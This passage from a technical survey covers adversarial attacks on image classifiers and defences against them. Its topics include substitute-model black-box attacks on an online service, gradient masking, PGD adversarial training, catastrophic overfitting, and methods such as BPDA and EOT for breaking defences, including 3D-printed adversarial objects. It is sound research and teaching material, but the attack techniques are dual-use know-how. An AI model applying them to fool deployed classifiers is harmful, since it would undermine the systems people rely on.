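A detector by Feinman and others was harder to defeat. It ran the network many times with random units switched off, and flagged images whose probabilities varied too much. The merged-classifier attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, so a designer who stopped there would have reported a partly successful defence. The softmax was again the cause. Because the detector's score came from probabilities, not logits, no single c worked, and Carlini and Wagner had to construct a different loss.

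### Attacking through a substitute

A few months before Carlini and Wagner's first paper, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had already got past distillation without its gradients. Their attacker knows neither the target's weights nor its training images, and can only submit inputs and read the predicted labels. The attack trains a substitute network as follows:

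1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each image x, create a new image x + λ·sign(∇ₓF(x)), where F is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave and λ is a small step, such as 0.1.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the old and new images together.

The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. In step 4, the attacker concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes fastest. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose new images instead, the substitute failed to learn.

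They tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them without revealing how. Starting from 150 MNIST images, six rounds produced a substitute with only 81.20% accuracy, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it at ε = 0.3. When they started instead from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00%, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the examples. The substitute therefore doesn't need to be an accurate copy, as long as its decision boundaries run in similar directions.

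The same paper named the problem with distillation "gradient masking", which occurs when a defence produces a model without useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training examples, is an extreme case because it has no gradient to follow. Such models still have adversarial examples, and an attacker can find them using another model's gradients. Papernot and colleagues distilled their own MNIST network at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the distilled networks, but succeeded at every temperature when they computed the adversarial examples on an undistilled substitute.

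They also found masking in adversarial training. A network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of the examples generated from the network itself at ε = 0.3, but 38.54% of those generated from a substitute. When they trained with ε = 0.3, the two figures were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against larger perturbations avoids masking.

### Gradient masking that nobody designed

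That conclusion was too optimistic. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied ImageNet networks trained on a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely class. It found masking at the full training budget of 16/256. The table gives the error rates of two versions of the Inception v3 network.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
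|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The second network is almost as accurate under the attack used in training as it is without an attack. But a perturbation computed on a different network causes more errors than one computed on the second network itself, which should not happen if the second network's gradients are informative. Using half the perturbation budget for a random step before computing the gradient raises the error to 64.8%. This attack causes more errors than one that takes two gradient steps, so a random first step is more effective than a gradient step.

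Single-step training allows this because it minimises the loss only at the point the single step reaches. That loss can be low because no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or because the step lands on a harmless perturbation while harmful ones exist elsewhere in the budget. The step depends on the gradient, which depends on the weights, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designers intended.

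This network's loss curved so sharply close to each image that the gradient there poorly predicted how the loss changed across the rest of the perturbation budget. A check for tiny gradients, like those distillation produced, would have missed this problem because the gradients' average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. Adversarial examples made on this network were also weaker against others. They raised the error of the undefended Inception v4 to 31.1%, while those from the ordinary Inception v3 raised it to 39.2%.

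By 2017, researchers had seen gradients masked by a defence's design and by training alone. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how a defence is built. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argued that masking is a matter of degree and proposed ways to measure it.

Transferring attacks from another model became a common test for gradient masking. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) revised distillation to fix the numerical problems, and reported similar error rates for direct and transferred attacks as a sign that the new version no longer masked gradients. If transferred attacks do more damage than direct ones, something is wrong with the gradients, but similar results may only mean that both attacks are weak.

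To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training examples on other networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained could not weaken them. For the larger network Inception-ResNet v2, this reduced the highest error under any of their transferred attacks from 34.5% with single-step training to 27.0%. The resulting network came first among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 defence competition, where attackers had no access to the weights. Attackers with full access could still defeat these networks with several gradient steps, or with a random step followed by a single gradient step.

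## Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, built a simple multi-step attack by repeating FGSM:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ)))

After each step of size α, clipping moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after every step, it can adjust as the slope of the loss changes. On the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and took 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16. They also tried a targeted version that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This version produces more striking mistakes than an untargeted attack, which on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

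### Photographs of printed adversarial examples

An attacker can't set pixel values directly if the network's input comes from a camera. To test whether small perturbations survive being photographed, Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and adversarial ImageNet images on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle. A program used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop out the images. Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations, then classified the cropped images.

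Their main measure was the destruction rate. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, this is the share that the network classified correctly again once they were printed and photographed. The table shows results at ε = 16, with 102 images in each experiment. For the last column, the attacker kept only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence in the wrong label.

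| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterated FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

FGSM was the weakest attack on digital images but the strongest on photographs of printed images. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values and are easier to destroy. This would also explain why selecting the most confident digital successes made FGSM's examples more likely to survive printing but the iterated attacks' examples less likely to. At ε = 2, though, printing and photographing still undid 61.1% of FGSM's successes.

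Unmodified attacks did worse in a later test. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed the perturbations from both FGSM and its multi-step successor, PGD, at budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. When the attacks computed their loss from the network's predictions on photographs of the printed images, the network's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. An ordinary attack's success may therefore depend on the printer and camera, but an attacker who accounts for them can do much better.

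### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet. After training on FGSM examples, the network was more accurate on images that FGSM had perturbed with ε = 8 (88.7%) than on ordinary images (76.6%).

They called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label in such a simple way that a network can learn to recognise the label from the result. The effect vanished when they used an iterated attack or one that does not need the correct label. In the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained earlier, only 79 of 10,000 labels leaked at ε = 0.3, which explains why nobody had noticed.

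*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack did not use correct labels, so recognising the label can't fully explain the effect. It also found that after one-step training, a small step in the attack's direction can lower the loss and make the image easier to classify.

Training on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class avoided label leaking, but gave almost no protection against iterated attacks. At ε = 16, the iterated least-likely-class attack reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5% and an ordinary network's to 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, but it didn't help. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

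### The PGD attack

A year later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made multi-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is iterated FGSM with a random start:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ and add α·sign(gradient) to δ.
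3. If δ is now outside the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation inside it. This is the projection. For the ℓ∞ norm it means clipping every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

An attacker can run all of this again from other random starts and keep the most damaging result.

An example with two input values shows why both the small steps and the random start matter. Suppose the loss depends on the perturbation as follows, with a budget of 0.3 for each value:

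L(δ₁, δ₂) = δ₁ + δ₂ − 8δ₁δ₂

The gradient is (1 − 8δ₂, 1 − 8δ₁). At the origin it equals (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (0.3, 0.3), where the loss is 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, below the starting loss of 0. Raising either value alone would increase the loss, but raising both to 0.3 makes the negative product term outweigh the linear terms.

Smaller steps alone don't solve the problem. With a step size of 0.1, PGD from the origin moves to (0.1, 0.1) and then to (0.2, 0.2), where both gradient entries are negative and send it back to (0.1, 0.1). It alternates between these two points forever, with losses of 0.12 and 0.08. An even smaller step would only keep it closer to (0.125, 0.125), where the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.125. The two values always receive the same update, so they never separate. Starting from (0.05, −0.02) breaks the symmetry:

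| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.468 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.720 |

At step 3, the projection cuts δ₁ from 0.35 to 0.30. The final loss of 0.72 is the highest within the budget. The mirror image, (−0.3, 0.3), has the same loss.

### A hundred thousand restarts

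In a real network, PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than elsewhere within the perturbation budget. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a few test images. The final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

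The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as random points within the budget. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. The two-value example also has separate maxima with equal losses, but the loss between them falls to 0.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no "first-order" attack, one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, which guarantees security only against attackers with limited computing power.

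The restarts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because every run used the same loss and update rule and could fail for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. The conjecture also has little bearing on networks with useless gradients. On a distilled network whose computed gradient is exactly zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the final losses could be just as tightly grouped.

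### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximisation is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimisation is training. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget changes its predicted label. PGD only estimates that maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

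At each training step, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a batch of images and updated the weights θ using only the perturbed versions. The update treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this in the ideal case. If a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of loss(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed.

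Replacing the 8 in the two-value example with a trainable weight, θ, shows how this works:

L(δ₁, δ₂) = δ₁ + δ₂ − θδ₁δ₂

For positive θ below 10/3, the worst perturbation is (0.3, 0.3), with a loss of 0.6 − 0.09θ, so training raises θ. Above 10/3, the worst perturbations are (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3), with a loss of 0.09θ, so training lowers θ. The maximum loss is smallest at θ = 10/3, where it equals 0.3.

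Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions. ReLU and max-pooling units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on these points. A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. They replied that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where that maximum is the highest point, so the update at least reduces the loss for the adversarial example that PGD found, though not necessarily for a worse one elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a misleading update, and that researchers usually stop the attack early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies the method by its good results in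 practice.

Ties between perturbations cause another difficulty. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any one worst perturbation lowers the maximum loss. At θ = 10/3, however, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are tied as the worst perturbations. A training step based on (0.3, 0.3) raises θ, which raises the loss at (0.3, −0.3) and therefore the maximum loss. In this example θ is already at its best value, but with many weights a step can raise the maximum loss even when another step would lower it. Latorre and others made this objection in 2023, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts, and proposed choosing the update from several adversarial examples at once. The case for ordinary PGD training is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily.

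### Capacity and the original results

A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the squares of side 2ε around them. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary, so Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks. On MNIST, they began with a tiny network whose first two layers had two and four filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making a network ten times wider raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 79.4% to 87.3%.

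The table gives the accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network after each of three kinds of training, tested at ε = 8/255. PGD training used seven steps of size 2/255.

| Training examples | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about eight percentage points and left more than half of the test images vulnerable to attack. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the trained network correctly classified 98.8% of unmodified digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the original tests, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Later tests with stronger attacks lowered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures only slightly.

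Part of the MNIST result comes from how simple the images are. The trained network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. This works well on digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but much less well on photographs. Thresholding alone isn't enough even on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made them misclassify every test image.

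### Why FGSM training collapses

The FGSM-trained network in the table did better under FGSM than on ordinary images, and failed completely under PGD. The two-value example shows how FGSM training can cause this. From the origin, FGSM moves to (0.3, 0.3) for every θ, so training always minimises 0.6 − 0.09θ. Until θ reaches 10/3, this is the true maximum loss, and training improves robustness. Beyond that point, raising θ still lowers the loss at (0.3, 0.3), so training keeps raising it, but the true maximum is now 0.09θ, which grows. At θ = 8, the training loss is −0.12 and the true maximum is 0.72.

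Real networks can switch suddenly from one state to the other, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. In one CIFAR-10 run from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), it occurred around the 23rd pass through the training set. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

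Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start from a random perturbation, η, and take one slightly larger step:

δ = clip(η + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(x + η, y)))

Here η is uniform between −ε and ε, and α = 1.25ε. They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

| Training attack | No attack | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
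| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues described FGSM training with a random start as being as effective as PGD training, but in their own table it was more than four points behind. The speed-up came largely from general training techniques, such as a learning rate that rises and then falls. FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with over 80 hours for the original PGD training, but PGD training with the same techniques took only 17 minutes. To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks and computed exactly how many test images had no adversarial example at ε = 0.1. The shares were 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD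 training, so for these networks the result does not depend on the strength of any attack.

They thought the random start worked because it let training examples cover the whole budget rather than only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the usual version, so variety in the training examples was unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which keeps FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. At ε = 8/255, it shortens the average perturbation to roughly the length plain FGSM produces with a step of 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that step, stopped before any collapse, gave 45.35% robust accuracy, and the random-start version gave 45.60%.

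The random start only postpones the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a network can also recover. In its experiment, training omitted the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed several times but ended up robust.

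Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between an image's input gradient and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the gradient at the image was almost useless for predicting gradients elsewhere within the budget. The same happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters. Their method, GradAlign, instead penalises low alignment in the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 16/255 but made FGSM training about three times slower.

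Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups into types such as larger random noise, adaptive step sizes and regularisation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a regulariser that limits one-step examples that lower the loss, as the FGSM example does in the two-value case at θ = 8. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and limiting them prevented it.

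Researchers still do not agree on what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in the input. The trigger would be the FGSM perturbation, much as in label leaking. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimising the loss does almost nothing to bring the network back. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images.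 It prevented the collapse in every run with a modified training loss but failed with plain FGSM training.

### How much PGD results depend on settings

A network's measured accuracy under PGD depends on the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the budget. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps from one start, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On their CIFAR-10 network, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by about four points, and changing other settings made little difference. Restarts hardly mattered on an ImageNet network that Wong and colleagues trained for ε = 2/255, where accuracy was 43.46% with one restart and 43.43% with ten. No fixed number of steps or restarts is enough for every network, so a tester has to increase both until accuracy stops falling.

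Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the loss and gradient at each of PGD's 20 steps on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. The budget had a large effect:

| Training budget | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

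The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves during the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concluded that networks with similar curves can differ greatly in robustness. However, the similarity is unsurprising, because he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by only about two points, and compared them with accuracies at ε = 0.2. His gradient measurements are more informative. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust network, trained at ε = 0.2. An unstable gradient therefore does not prove a collapse like the one in FGSM training. Durgule used one small architecture and did not vary the number or size of the steps.

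Pan compared step counts on a network undergoing catastrophic overfitting at ε = 8/255. Measured by PGD with three steps of 2/255, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, but under ten-step PGD it collapsed. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, so from most starting points they can't reach the far side of the allowed range.

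## Obfuscated gradients: three causes, five warning signs and three remedies

Extra PGD steps help only if the gradient points in a useful direction. Some defences are built in a way that breaks the gradient, and against these a hundred steps may do no better than one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish this from the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues found, where training had produced gradients that misled the attack. A defence with obfuscated gradients contains an identifiable part that makes its gradients useless, whether or not its designers intended this, so an attacker can look for that part and work around it.

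### Three ways to break a gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation without a usable derivative. Suppose the toy classifier from the first section sits behind a preprocessor that rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) passes through unchanged and still scores 0.4. Lowering the third value to 0.46 has no effect, because it rounds back to 0.5. Lowering it to 0.44 makes it round to 0.4, and the score drops by 0.3. The score is therefore a step function, flat almost everywhere, with jumps where no derivative exists. Backpropagation returns a gradient of zero, and PGD stays wherever it starts.

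Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, as can differentiable functions whose gradients point in the wrong direction. One such function is a detector that measures an image's distance to its nearest neighbours. Its gradient is calculated with the current neighbours held fixed, but the nearest neighbours change as the image changes.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make new random choices for every input, such as which of the network's units to switch off or how to resize the image. A gradient computed with one set of choices is correct for that set. But the defence chooses again when it classifies the finished image, so the attacker has optimised the image against a different classifier.

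Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into the next, as some purification methods do when they clean an image through a long optimisation. Backpropagation through this loop multiplies the derivatives of all its steps, as it would in a very deep network. Over 200 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% per step falls to less than a billionth of its original size, while one that grows by 10% per step becomes about 190 million times larger.

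### Five warning signs

Some attacks should be at least as strong as others. When an attack expected to be weaker succeeds more often in an experiment, the stronger attack has failed to find perturbations that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five such anomalies.

**One-step attacks beat iterated attacks.** PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then continue, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local maximum. Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet network showed a similar pattern, as a random first step harmed it more than a gradient step. PGD can also do worse when its steps are too small to reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

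**Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** An attacker who knows the weights can still run any black-box attack, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020), high accuracy under white-box attacks and low accuracy under black-box attacks strongly indicate obfuscated gradients. If accuracy under black-box attacks is moderate instead, the defence probably combines obfuscation with some real robustness.

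**Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success.** An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the image with a picture of something else, so an unbounded attack should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%. The toy classifier gives the input (0, 1, 0, 1) a score of −3.5, with or without rounding. PGD never reaches that input from the original one, however large its budget, because the gradient is zero.

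**Random search succeeds where gradients fail.** A search of 100,000 or more random perturbations should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, because random directions rarely raise the loss much. Against the rounded toy classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, about 1.2% of random perturbations change the label, but PGD started from the original input never does. The sign is easy to see here because the classifier has only four input values. With thousands, random search usually fails even against an undefended network, so a failed search is weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

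**A larger budget does not help.** Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and it should rise clearly when the budget grows a lot. If the rate stays flat, the attack isn't making use of the larger perturbations.

An anomaly proves only that the measured robust accuracy is too high. To find out by how much, evaluators need an attack that works despite the obfuscated gradients.

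### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to overcome shattered gradients. The attack computes the output with the real defence. During backpropagation, it replaces the part that lacks a useful derivative with a smooth function that gives similar outputs, and uses that function's derivative.

In the simplest case, the defence is a preprocessor, g, that changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, can then serve as the stand-in. Its derivative is 1, which gives

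∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image. Researchers had already used this trick, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks with non-differentiable parts.

In the toy example, g(x) = x and the classifier's gradient is w = (2, −1, 3, −2). One signed step with ε = 0.06 goes as follows:

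| Stage | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.4 |
| After the step, before rounding | (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.76) | −0.08 |
| After rounding | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 |

The label changes, and by a wider margin than without the preprocessor, because rounding enlarges every change from 0.06 to 0.1. Rounding adds no robustness in the ℓ∞ norm at this input. With or without it, an attacker can fool the classifier if ε is above 0.05 but not if it is below. FGSM on the unprotected classifier finds the same perturbation, so a transferred attack would also have succeeded where PGD failed.

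The stand-in belongs only on the backward pass, because using it on the forward pass too would attack a different classifier. DeepFool's perturbation for the unprotected toy classifier gives an input of about (0.555, 0.423, 0.432, 0.745), where the score is just below zero. An attack that replaced rounding with the identity on both passes would stop there, as if the label had changed. But the real preprocessor rounds these values to (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7), which score 0.1, so the label is still the same. BPDA computes the real score at every step, so it would continue. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

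The stand-in's derivative has to point in roughly the right direction. If a preprocessor inverted the brightness of every pixel, using the identity as the stand-in would give every entry of the gradient the wrong sign. An attacker can instead train a network to imitate the defence. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (*Keep It Real*, 2025) attacked defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classification. They tried BPDA with the identity and with a U-Net, an image-to-image network, which they trained to reproduce the compressor's output. They reasoned that if a compressor mainly masks gradients, the U-Net should supply useful ones. Their two best attacks were BPDA with the U-Net and PGD through the compressor itself.

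Because BPDA's gradients are approximate, it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. It can also help against a differentiable defence whose exact gradients don't guide the attack to adversarial examples.

### EOT: averaging over random draws

Against a randomised defence, the attacker can aim for a high average loss over all the random draws the defence might make. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a transformation t drawn from a distribution T, the attack solves

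maximise over δ the average over t ~ T of loss(t(x + δ), y)

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws at each step:

gradient ≈ (1/k)·[∇ₓ loss(t₁(x + δ), y) + … + ∇ₓ loss(t_k(x + δ), y)]

Averaging k independent draws divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k. Suppose a defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each weight of the toy classifier whenever it runs. The second weight is −1, and a single draw gives it the wrong sign 37% of the time, which would send a signed step the wrong way. Averaging 10 draws reduces this to 15%, and 25 draws to 5%, but k draws require k times as many gradient computations. If the defence is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA within each draw and then average.

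EOT began as a way to attack physical objects. An adversarial image often stops working when the camera moves, so *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) optimised one perturbation for many views at once. The attack changed the colours on an object's surface and treated everything between the surface and the classifier, including rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors, as a random transformation. For a fixed pose and lighting, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of the surface colours plus a constant, so the derivative is easy to compute. At each step the attack averaged the loss over 40 poses, at least eight of them new.

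In simulation, they tried 20 random target classes for each of ten objects. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random poses. They then 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints:

| Object | Target label | Classified as target | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

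The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

A perturbation that works from nearly every viewpoint should also survive a defence that rotates or resizes the image at random. Athalye and colleagues concluded that defences based on random transformations are not secure, but their discussion of EOT's limits suggests a narrower claim. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. That transformation would be useless as a defence because it also erases the image. But a milder one could still leave no small perturbation that works on most random draws, in which case EOT would fail.

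### Reparameterisation: searching among clean images

Some purification defences use an optimisation loop, g, to replace each input with the nearest image that looks like the training data. Differentiating through the loop gives vanishing or exploding gradients. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. This requires a differentiable function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Substituting x = h(z) turns the defended classifier f(g(x)) into f(h(z)), which the attacker can differentiate without going through the loop.

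Suppose the first two values are equal in all ordinary inputs to the toy classifier, and a purifier searches for the nearest input with this property. The attacker can then use h(z₁, z₂, z₃) = (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₃), which gives a score of z₁ + 3z₂ − 2z₃ − 0.5. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) scores 0.1. Moving each z by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score gives (0.48, 0.48, 0.48, 0.72), which scores −0.02. The first two values are still equal, so the purifier changes nothing and the label is wrong.

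For images, h can be a generative network, G, which turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a realistic picture. If the defence purifies images by searching for the closest output of G, the attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·loss(G(z))

This has the same form as the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the loss is low when the label is wrong. The attack starts from the z whose image G(z) is closest to the original, and it differentiates through G only once per step.

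Reparameterisation assumes that the purifier leaves h(z) unchanged. In practice, an optimisation loop may stop early or settle on a different image, and its output may no longer be adversarial. This happened with one of the nine defences in the 2018 study, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had to attack it with BPDA instead.

### A defence that passed all five tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cautioned that their five signs might not cover every case of masked gradients, but many researchers began to treat the list as a test that could rule them out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that did so and give a counterexample.

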